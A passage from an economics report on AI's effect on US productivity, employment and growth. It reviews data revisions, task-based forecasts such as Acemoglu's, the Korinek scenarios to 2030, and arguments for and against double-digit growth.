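| Manufacturing, year to the third quarter of 2026 | −0.1% |
| Nonfinancial corporations, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 5.0% |

The 4.9% is the highest quarterly figure since 2020, but the first estimate for the same quarter, published a month earlier, was 3.6%. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), also gave a lower yearly figure in November. Early in 2026, BLS had reduced its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That revision and the growth in the last quarter of 2025 together raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. Revisions can therefore be as large as the effect researchers are looking for.

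Productivity has grown 0.8 points a year faster since 2019 than it did from 2007 to 2019, which adds up to more than 5% of output, but only 0.1 points a year faster than the average since 1947. Whether there is a speedup for AI to explain therefore depends on the baseline. The current period also began three years before ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small and that the recent pickup mostly has older causes. They did most of the analysis in June, but the later figures don't change the point about timing.

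The economist Alex Imas first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains in experiments had not reached the national figures, then decided after the upward revisions in March 2026 that they were starting to. But *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the boom disappears after correcting for cyclical changes in hours and in how intensively firms use their workers and machines. For example, a courier who delivers ten parcels an hour instead of eight because orders have picked up looks more productive, even with the same van and route-planning software.

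Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai in July that growth in 2024 and 2025 had not come from total factor productivity (TFP), and that TFP was falling in 2026. The strong third quarter may have reversed the fall, but labour productivity figures alone can't show that, because much of any improvement in them could come from extra equipment.

If AI is raising productivity, the effect should appear first where people use it most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds some support for this. Since generative AI appeared, productivity in the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecoms, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. However, technology firms also cut staff after overhiring during the pandemic, which raises output per hour with or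 without AI. The sector is also small, so its gains have a limited effect on national growth. If a sector with 5% of national output speeds up by four points a year, national growth rises by 0.2 points.

The US national accounts have no line for AI, so there is no simple way to separate out its contribution. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, looked for indirect evidence by comparing industries. In their main model, AI appears to raise productivity and save on other inputs, but the result is less robust when they set up the model differently.

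### Missing jobs

Firms could also use AI to produce the same amount with fewer people. The most worrying figures come from *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group. According to the report, the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report treats AI as a possible cause.

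AI is unlikely to have started the decline. In April 2023 ChatGPT had been out for five months, and later that year only about 4% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. By then, interest rates had risen steeply, and many technology firms had more staff than they needed. AI may well have held back hiring since.

There is stronger evidence that AI has reduced employment among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. The researchers compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year for the whole firm can't explain the result. But the same pattern would appear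 if a firm had hired too many junior programmers in 2021 and later cut back.

By September, research linking graduates' subjects to their jobs and pay had strengthened the case for AI's role, but it hadn't ruled out overhiring by the technology industry as a cause (reviewed in Hill, 2026, *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*). Highfill and Samuels, however, found that AI was associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, the opposite of what the payroll records suggest.

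AI may affect pay before it affects jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) uses records of what people do with Claude to measure how exposed 321 occupations are to AI. It finds no effect on employment in the most exposed occupations, but it reports what it calls a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023. It estimates the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is plausible only if the level of pay, rather than its growth rate, is 6.7% lower, which would be a big effect. The loss was largest among low-paid service workers, and top earners had no clear loss. This makes it doubtful that AI is the main cause, since the heaviest users include well-paid programmers.

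None of this is close to Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment. If AI caused all 1.5 million missing jobs, and each meant one more unemployed person, the unemployment rate would be about 0.9 points higher. If the remaining workers produced as much as the larger workforce would have, output per worker would be about 0.9% higher, a gain of less than 0.3 points a year since April 2023.

### Electricity, computers and the J-curve

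Slow results are normal for a major technology. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. Large gains came only when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work, usually in a new building.

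Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US productivity growth rose about eight years later and stayed high for roughly a decade.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson give a reason for such delays. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to train people and redesign their work. Statisticians count the hours this takes as an input, but mostly don't count the new skills and routines as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, like the letter J.

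For example, suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a day. The firm assigns five of them to work out how to use AI, and output falls to 95. A year later all 100 are back at their usual work and make 110 units a day. Measured productivity falls by 5% and then rises by 16%, although the true improvement is 10%. After adjusting for this kind of investment in computers and software, the three economists estimated that American TFP in 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

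Furman sees firms at each stage of this curve. Some have hired people to experiment with AI and are less productive for now. Most haven't started using it on a large scale, while perhaps a tenth have learned how and are gaining a lot. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) forecasts a small national effect while adoption is low, and possibly a large one within this decade.

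One advantage of AI over electricity is that it needs no new factory buildings. Nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using AI by late 2024, a faster spread than that of personal computers or the internet at the same stage, according to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026). But using a chatbot is more like replacing a factory's steam engine with one big electric motor than rearranging the factory to make better use of electricity.

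### Can we tell a delay from no effect?

The J-curve can be used to excuse weak productivity figures, because a technology that will never raise productivity looks the same at first as one that will raise it later. But unmeasured investment reduces measured growth only while that investment is increasing. For it to mask a true gain of one percentage point a year, firms would have to increase their unmeasured spending on AI by 1% of GDP, or about $340 billion, every year. After three years they would be spending about $1 trillion a year on training and reorganisation, more than on data centres.

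Firms are unlikely to be spending $1 trillion on adapting to AI, since Carollo and colleagues report that most use it lightly or not at all. Spending on that scale is still possible, because companies often spent more on reorganising around computers than on the computers themselves. Productivity statistics could be missing a gain of a few tenths of a point because of the J-curve, but probably not a much larger one.

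Waiting for more national data won't settle the question of small gains either. Suppose productivity growth in a typical year differs from its trend by 1.2 points for reasons unrelated to AI. The average over several years is more reliable, with a typical error of 1.2 divided by the square root of the number of years. If we want AI's effect to be at least twice that error:

years needed = (2 × 1.2 ÷ effect on yearly growth)²

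| Effect of AI on yearly growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points, the extra TFP growth that Karger's economists expected | 144 |
| 1 point, roughly what they expected if AI progress is rapid | 6 |
| 8 points, growth of 10% instead of 2% | 1 |

This assumes we know what the trend would have been without AI, so the true waits are longer. By the end of 2031, national statistics should clearly confirm or refute the largest forecasts, but they won't show whether a small effect exists.

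We can use firms' records to tell sooner than national statistics allow whether AI's gains are only delayed. If they are, early adopters should pull ahead of similar firms that adopt later, and the later adopters should then catch up. The evidence from the software company is mixed. Its developers gained more as they used AI more, which fits slow learning. But the average gain was about as large three months after adoption (32%) as after six (27%), and only somewhat larger after nine (41%).

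The gap between commits and releases on GitHub would be a better test, because it doesn't depend on guessing the economy's trend. Commits have risen 180%, but releases only 30%. If firms are still reorganising, releases should start to catch up over the next few years as firms speed up review and testing. If releases are still only 30% higher in 2029, despite much better models, firms' need for time to adapt will no longer be a convincing explanation for the gap.

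## Economic estimates built up from tasks

A small effect of AI won't be visible in national statistics by 2031, so economists who want a figure sooner build one up from individual tasks. They estimate what share of the country's work AI can help with, what share of that work firms will use it for, and how much it saves each time. Many of the best-known forecasts come from multiplying these estimates, but their results differ by a factor of ten or more.

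### The formula

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Take $100 of the economy's output. Exposed tasks, the ones AI could do or noticeably speed up, account for $20 of it. Using AI is worth the cost for 23% of those tasks, or $4.60. Labour makes up 53.5% of that, or $2.46, and AI saves 27% of the labour cost, which is 66 cents. The country can now make the same $100 of output for $99.34, so its TFP has risen by about 0.66%. In general:

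TFP gain = share of the economy exposed × share of that worth automating × cost saving × labour share

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.66% over ten years

The 0.71% that people often quote comes from an earlier version of the paper, which used a labour share of 57%.

The formula applies Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If one activity becomes a little more productive, the whole economy's TFP rises by that improvement times the activity's share of spending. The theorem assumes efficient markets, and it is exact only for small changes, because big changes in cost also change what people spend money on. Suppose AI makes a tenth of the economy's work cheaper. The table compares the formula with exact calculations for three values of the elasticity of substitution between that work and the rest.

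| Fall in the cost of that work | Gain by the formula | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 11% | 21% | 58% |

The elasticity hardly matters when the saving is 10%, but it matters more than anything else when the saving is 99%, and economists don't agree on its value. The formula is therefore good enough for savings like Acemoglu's, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if AI made most office work almost free.

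### Why two estimates differ tenfold

In June 2024 the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* and got ten times his result:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 6.8% over ten years

The table uses the inputs from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, which compares the two papers. The last column shows what Acemoglu would have found if he had changed only that input.

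| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |

Acemoglu expects firms to use AI for 4.6% of the economy's work by about 2034, while Aghion and Bunel expect 30%. This 6.5-fold difference comes from the first two inputs, and the exposed share contributes the most. The economists disagree much less about how much AI helps when people use it.

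Both papers date from 2024 and take their inputs from older studies. Acemoglu's 20% is from a 2023 study that rated whether a language model could greatly shorten each task. Aghion and Bunel's 60% is from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and they assume that the share of tasks is about the same as the share of GDP. The lower figure now looks too low, because AI agents can do long jobs on a computer that no model could do in 2023. By a cautious count that Korinek and colleagues use, people in late 2025 were already making significant use of Claude for tasks that fill 14% of American working time. About 62% of American workers have office, sales, management or professional jobs, so 60% would cover nearly all of that work. That is plausible by 2034 if "exposed" means only that AI speeds the work up.

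Acemoglu's 23% is the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) and is the share of tasks for which the software was worth its price at the time. Aghion and Bunel object that computing gets cheaper every year. If its cost falls by 22% a year, which is one estimate, the share rises to about 50% in ten years, or to about 80% if the cost halves every year.

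The price of AI is already only a minor obstacle for some firms, such as the software company that doubled its code changes. But Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, says that companies outside technology have begun to treat their AI bills as a cost to cut (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). Acemoglu's 23% could turn out about right for a different reason, which is that firms may not use AI where it would be profitable because they haven't reorganised their work around it.

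Aghion and Bunel get their 40% saving by adding a trial of programmers to the two early trials behind Acemoglu's 27%. Newer trials outside software have mostly found savings nearer to 20%, but they tested people with chatbots or simple tools. Estimates from people's conversations with Claude imply that AI makes a task about five times as fast, a saving of 80%. According to *AI Economics* (2026), putting Claude usage data into the same framework gives 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. That range is probably too high, because people choose to use Claude for the tasks it suits best.

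The labour share hardly affects the result. A reasonable set of inputs for December 2026 might be 40% of tasks exposed to AI, 50% of those worth automating, a 35% saving and a labour share of 55%. These give a gain of 3.9% over ten years, or about 0.4 points a year. This is almost six times Acemoglu's estimate, but far too small to bring growth near 10%.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues built a fuller model for their Anthropic working paper of September 2026. It divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers have office, sales, management and professional jobs, and AI can do some of their tasks. The second group is everyone else, such as electricians and builders. AI doesn't affect their work before 2030 in the model, which leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

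Suppose law firms begin to use AI to review contracts. Some reviews involve AI and others don't, so the share of all work done with AI depends on which tasks it can do and how widely it has spread. A lawyer who reviews contracts with AI's help gets more done. When AI reviews a contract alone, the money that would have paid the lawyer pays for computers instead. Computers and other capital then earn a higher return, which attracts investment. The law firms need fewer people, while people in a richer country want more houses and repairs, so some of those who lose their jobs have to find work in construction and repair.

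The table shows the main inputs and results at the start of 2030. It gives GDP, TFP and the capital stock as percentages above what they would have been without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
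| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The task formula still gives a good approximation of the TFP gain. For the substantial scenario:

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 3.2%

Here the labour share comes first, and 0.45 is the logarithm that corresponds to a 36% fall in cost. GDP rises much more than TFP because AI attracts so much investment. In the substantial scenario, the extra capital accounts for about five of the 8.3 percentage points of GDP growth. Acemoglu's 0.66% is a TFP estimate, so it is comparable with the scenario's 3.1% rise in TFP, not the 8.3% rise in GDP.

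The researchers write that the scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". Nobody can average the three, or treat the middle one as the most likely, without adding probabilities of their own. The economists who commented on a draft didn't agree about which scenarios were realistic either. Some thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

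### Job search, capital and research

In the model, job losses reduce output more when it is hard to change occupation. In normal times, about one in seven people who find work moves between the two groups. In the extreme scenario, such moves are much harder, since a software engineer can't quickly become a nurse or an electrician, and unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9%.

The faster pay falls, the less of the damage takes the form of unemployment. If pay adjusted at once, cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI, but only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If pay hardly adjusted, they would earn slightly more, but 24% would be unemployed. In the main version, they earn 11.5% less. The gain in GDP would also be larger if pay adjusted at once, at 36.6% instead of 32.4%.

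The supply of capital affects the results even more. The main version assumes that a 1% rise in the return on capital attracts 3% more capital. If it attracts only 1% more, the extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32% to 21%, and the average wage is 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. Wages are lower in this case because workers have lost many of their tasks, and the machines that would make their remaining work more productive are scarce and expensive. If investors supplied any amount of capital at today's return, GDP would be 43% higher and the average wage 30% higher.

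Capital is already getting more expensive. Lichtenberg reports that long-term interest rates in rich countries have risen by about one percentage point since early 2026, and that Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, attributes this partly to borrowing for AI. Hatzius estimates that the rise will reduce GDP by a total of 0.6% if it lasts. The model's assumption may therefore be optimistic, though the researchers chose it partly because companies can build data centres in a year or two.

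Faster research contributes little by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. In the model, research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so when GDP is 32% higher, research gets 32% more resources. The stock of useful ideas then grows by 2.0% a year instead of 1.67%. Since most of the rise in GDP comes late, the stock is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would otherwise have been. If the extra resources continued, it would eventually be about 10% larger, but that would take decades, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

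This probably understates AI's effect on research. The model assumes that AI helps a laboratory only as much as the average business, although research is mostly the kind of work AI is good at. It also leaves out the effect of research on AI itself, except through its assumptions about how good AI becomes. The researchers call their result a likely lower bound. But even a much larger boost to research would have little time to raise productivity by 2030. If AI doubled the country's research input tomorrow, the model's equation would put ideas only about 4.5% ahead of where they would otherwise be at the start of 2030, which would add less than 3% to TFP. Models of explosive growth get much larger effects by assuming that better AI speeds up the research that improves it.

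### The extreme scenario and Amodei's forecasts

Amodei has called growth of 10–20% a year plausible and warned of 10–20% unemployment by May 2030. The extreme scenario falls within both ranges, with growth of 15.4% and unemployment of 11.9%. Its growth is slightly below the 17.1% that the same model calculates from the expectations of Anthropic's staff. The paper shows what would have to happen for Amodei to be right, but it isn't evidence for his view, because it doesn't give the scenario a probability.

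The paper's starting values imply that AI was doing about 1.4% of American work in mid-2026 (14% of tasks, used 10% of the time). That share has to grow about 2.4-fold every year to reach 30% by the start of 2030. AI also has to do nearly all of that work alone and cut its cost by more than half.

Amodei expects AI that can do anything a person can do through a computer by about June 2028, a bolder forecast than the extreme scenario, in which AI affects about 80% of cognitive work in January 2030. If he is right about the technology, firms would still have to start using AI for most of their office work within about 18 months for the scenario to happen. The Census Bureau found that only 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, though these firms employed 32% of workers.

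We will be able to see which path the economy is on before 2030. On the paper's growth curves, AI should be doing about 2% of all work at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one. Surveys may not be precise enough to distinguish 2% from 4%, but 7% would be easy to detect because it would be five times the mid-2026 level. GDP will be less useful as an early test, since almost all of the difference in GDP between the scenarios appears after 2027.

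### Banks and public institutions

Other institutions publish their estimates in different units, so the table converts them to extra TFP growth per year. It divides figures for labour productivity or GDP by 1.5, because labour productivity usually rises about one and a half times as much as TFP once firms have bought the equipment they need. Most of the published figures and dates come from Cunningham.

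| Estimate | Published figure | TFP growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | US labour productivity +1.5 points a year for ten years, once adoption is wide | 1.0 |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2023 | US growth +0.1 points in 2027, +0.4 in 2034 | 0.1, rising to 0.3 |
| Acemoglu, 2024, later revised | US TFP +0.66% in ten years | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, June 2024 | TFP +6.8% in ten years | 0.7 |
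| OECD, 2024 | US TFP +0.25 to 0.6 points a year | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| International Monetary Fund, April 2025 | European productivity +1% in five years | 0.2 |
| OECD, June 2025 | Labour productivity +0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the most exposed countries | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, September 2025 | US productivity +1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 |
| Korinek and colleagues, September 2026 | Three scenarios to 2030 | 0.1, 0.5 or 2.1 |

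Three of the lowest estimates rely on the same figure. Acemoglu, the International Monetary Fund and Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, all take the 23% from the same study of computer vision, although Penn Wharton assumes that 40% of GDP is exposed, twice Acemoglu's share. If the 23% is too low, all three estimates are too low.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a model that includes effects between industries, which the simple formula leaves out. Productivity gains in one industry can reduce costs in others, but spending can also move towards industries where AI helps less. If AI makes accounting cheap and haircuts stay expensive, haircuts become a larger part of the economy and pull average growth down.

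Methods that don't start from tasks give similar answers. Aghion and Bunel also looked at earlier technologies and found that productivity growth rose by 1.3 points a year in Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in America's computer boom around 2000. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, started from companies' investment in software and research. He expects AI to add up to 1 point a year to US labour productivity growth and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*. The historical comparison is useful only if AI turns out to be about as important as electricity or computers, which AI companies dispute.

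### Estimates that have changed

The OECD economists raised their estimate for US TFP growth from 0.25–0.6 points a year to 0.3–0.9, according to the newer abstract that himaginary (2025) quotes in *奇跡か伝説か?* By 2026, expectations had risen enough to change what counts as a low estimate. In 2024, many readers took Acemoglu's figure of 0.66% over ten years as a sober central forecast. In the 2026 modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the lowest of three, TFP gains 0.7% in the six years to 2030, and some reviewers thought even that was too low.

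The forecast with the nearest date is from Goldman Sachs, which predicted in October 2023 that AI would start to have a measurable effect on US growth in 2027, adding 0.1 percentage points and bringing growth to 2%, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US Global Long Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023). That year begins in less than a month, but nobody will be able to check so small a number. Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that detecting a steady effect of 0.1 points would take 576 years of data.

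Growth from spending on AI will also be easy to mistake for the productivity gains forecast in 2023. In September 2026 Hatzius put AI's current net contribution to measured US growth at about 0.1 points (Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026)). That matches the number in the 2023 forecast, but it came up in a discussion of spending on AI, whereas the forecast was about people getting more done. By October, Hatzius expected the boost from the AI boom to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Growth could therefore slow in 2027 even if AI starts to raise productivity that year.

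Goldman Sachs's own account of past technologies suggests that 2027 is too early. The bank notes that electric motors and personal computers showed up in national data only after about half of the businesses they affected had adopted them. AI was well short of that in late 2025. The bank's more recent *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) also points to a later date, forecasting growth of about 2.1% a year for 2025–2029, with AI adding more in the early 2030s.

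Hatzius still expects the investment to raise productivity. Slok is more doubtful, noting that TFP shows no AI effect so far, even after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. With AI doing 1.4% of the country's work, the task formula implies a total TFP gain of only about 0.3% by mid-2026, so we should expect Slok's observation in any of the three scenarios.

### What the formula leaves out

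The formula counts only savings on work that people already do. If a family that never paid for a tutor starts using AI to teach its children algebra, no existing task has become cheaper, so the formula counts no gain. It also leaves out improvements in quality. If a lawyer takes as long as before but makes half as many mistakes, the labour cost is unchanged, so the improvement isn't counted. Penn Wharton warns that its projections exclude both new products and better quality.

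These gains could become large, since much of what people buy today didn't exist a century ago. But so far there is little sign of them in software, where we would expect them first. AI has helped programmers release many more apps, but total use of new apps hasn't risen. Some new products may also do harm. Acemoglu gives the example of algorithms for manipulating people online, which can add to GDP while making people worse off.

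The biggest omission is probably the gains from reorganising firms. The trials behind the 27% and 40% savings gave AI to people who kept the same jobs in the same firms, so they couldn't measure gains like those factories made when they were rearranged around electricity. A company that designed its work around agents from the start might save much more, but such gains will take years to spread because most firms would have to change how they operate.

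Adjustment costs, by contrast, reduce the gains, especially before 2031. The formula leaves out the cost of training staff, checking AI's work and running old and new systems side by side, as well as the output lost while people look for new jobs. Hatzius expects AI to raise productivity partly by disrupting the labour market, which he says hurts the economy in the short run. Goldman has found that, outside manufacturing, US industries where more firms use AI have slower employment growth and higher unemployment. That is only a correlation, but if AI is the cause, some of the losses will come before most of the gains.

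## Whether AI could bring double-digit growth

The task formula doesn't give growth near 10% a year with realistic inputs, but Amodei and others who think such growth is possible are relying on a different process. If AI can replace workers completely, a country can build more AI workers as it builds more factories, and use the extra output to build still more.

### A workforce that factories can build

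A simple growth model shows how much difference this makes. Output depends on workers and on capital, meaning buildings and machines:

output = constant × capital^0.4 × workers^0.6

Doubling both capital and labor doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 32% (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32), because the same number of people have to run twice as many machines.

Suppose each worker has $600,000 of capital and produces $150,000 a year. The country invests 20% of its output, or $30,000 per worker. Each year 5% of the capital, also $30,000, wears out, so investment only replaces the loss and output stays the same. If the country invested 40% instead, output would rise by 59% over several decades and then stop growing. As long as the number of people limits output, only better technology can keep it growing.

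Now suppose companies can buy an AI worker, including any robot body it needs, that does everything a person does. Suppose also that AI workers wear out at 5% a year and cost nothing to run, and that investors put their money wherever it earns the most.

| Price of an AI worker | Growth in the first year | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Not for sale | 0% | 0% |
| $100,000 | 15% | 2.5% |
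| $50,000 | 30% | 6.3% |
| $20,000 | 70% | 15% |

This example assumes that technology never improves. Growth is fastest at the start, when each new AI worker has plenty of machines to use, and it stays above 10% only if AI workers are cheap. The first-year figures aren't realistic, because if AI workers cost $20,000 each, the United States would have to build about 240 million of them in a single year.

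Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many models of this kind. In their terms, AI that replaces labour lets capital "self-replicate", while AI that does research lets it "self-improve", which speeds up growth further. They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons to expect growth about ten times as fast as today's. An AI workforce can grow along with the economy, it can grow much faster than a human population, and automating many tasks within a few years produces a burst of extra output. They examine nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find that none decisively rules out such growth, though it may still be unlikely.

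Their first reason comes from history. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that for most of the past 10,000 years, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth sped up. This loop broke in the late 19th century, when rising incomes stopped leading to larger populations, but AI workers would restore it.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu also points out that many countries have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. But those countries could copy existing machines and methods, and the United States has nobody to copy. Clancy objects that a model becomes less reliable the further it gets from the conditions it was designed for.

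### What would have to go right

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, from September 2026, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue that growth above 10% is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast. They hold this view even though they think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening and accept that in a textbook model this can lead to explosive growth.

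That baseline is much higher than the 2.5% that economists expected in Karger's survey, but double-digit growth would be far more extreme. At 16.6% a year, people would be ten times as rich in 15 years and 100 times as rich in 30.

According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to all hold. If each had a 70% chance and they were unrelated, the chance of all five would be 17%. But they are related, because AI that could automate research would probably speed up automation elsewhere too. Multiplying the odds therefore understates the chance of double-digit growth.

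One assumption behind forecasts of double-digit growth is that AI will automate work quickly and throughout the economy. But even if AI could design an apartment block in an afternoon, the builder would still need a permit, concrete and plumbers. The economist Bryan Caplan has a separate bet that world output won't double within a year by 2043. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, he asks how output could double that fast where it takes a decade to get building permits.

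The best reply is that double-digit growth may not require AI to automate everything. In a model by the research group Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating 50–70% of them (Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*). This weakens the assumption of full automation, but the model still requires far more automation than there was in mid-2026, when AI was doing only about 1.4% of American work. Caplan's permits could keep that share well below 30% for years.

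### Why falling prices hold growth back

People also have to keep spending a large part of their income on whatever AI automates. This assumption is the least obvious of the five, and it matters because of how statisticians calculate growth. As Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains, they weight the growth of each product by its share of spending:

growth = (share A × growth of A) + (share B × growth of B) + …

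Suppose half of spending goes on things AI can make, such as software and legal advice, whose output grows by 30% a year. The other half goes on things AI can't make, such as haircuts and houses, whose output grows by 2%. The economy then grows by 16% a year (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2%).

As legal advice becomes plentiful, its price falls, but most people don't want ten times as many contracts, so they may spend the savings on a bigger house. The table shows growth if the share of spending on AI-made things falls, stays at half or rises. In the "falls" column, each time the quantity of AI-made things doubles relative to everything else, spending on them halves relative to everything else.

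| | Share falls | Share stays at half | Share rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| After 5 years | 8% | 16% | 20% |
| After 10 years | 4% | 16% | 24% |
| After 15 years | 3% | 16% | 26% |

In the "falls" column, AI-made things are only 8% of spending after ten years, even though people have almost 14 times as many of them. Economists call this Baumol's effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that industries with fast-growing productivity often shrink as a share of the economy, with farming the classic case. Aghion, Jones and Jones write in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

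The "falls" column is the most realistic for many products. Factory automation made goods cheaper in the 1990s and 2000s, and people bought more of them, but durable goods such as cars and furniture eventually shrank as a share of consumer spending, according to a report quoted in *AI and extreme economic outcomes*. Jones and Tonetti (2026) reach a similar view from US history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft whose numbers may still change. They find that on individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation therefore raises productivity by moving tasks from people to faster-improving machines, but the tasks left to people still limit overall growth.

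Moll and Imas list several things that could stay scarce, including messy jobs, physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because a person provides them. For example, a patient might accept a diagnosis from AI but want a human nurse. The best reply is that cheap substitutes often appear for things that seem impossible to automate. Baumol's example was the string quartet, which needs as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago. Yet most people who listen to a quartet today hear a recording, which costs them almost nothing.

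Baumol's effect is a stronger argument against lasting double-digit growth than against a short burst before 2031. Even in the "falls" column, growth averages about 13% over the first five years. The starting condition, that AI-made things account for half of spending and grow by 30% a year, is harder to meet. If they were 5% of spending, the economy would grow by only 3.4%.

### Buyers, attacks and research

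Another assumption is that people will buy the extra output and firms will invest enough to produce it. Suppose a firm replaces an accountant who earned $80,000 with AI that costs $10,000. The owners gain $70,000, but rich people usually spend less of each extra dollar than accountants do, so shops may lose sales. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas traces this worry to the writers Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford. Ford argued that an economy built on mass production must decline once automation takes away most people's wages.

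Total spending doesn't fall if the owners invest their $70,000 in a data centre or a robot factory. *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers the extreme case of a fully automated economy. Using US data on what each industry buys from the others, it estimates that such an economy could double in about a year if it concentrated on the industries it needs to reproduce itself. It would need few shoppers during that time. But private investors build robot factories because they expect customers eventually, and they may lose patience. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) warns that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify the technology companies' $1 trillion investment in AI.

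Moll and Imas also assume that double-digit growth is possible only if AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of what the economy produces. The direct damage would have to be enormous to prevent such growth. If an attack closed a tenth of the economy for a month, it would reduce that year's output by about 0.8%, and growth would recover the next year. AI can also help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers use them. Fear of attacks could do more harm than the attacks, for example if banks and hospitals kept AI agents away from their most important systems. That harm would come from slower automation, so cyberattacks look like the weakest of the five as a separate objection.

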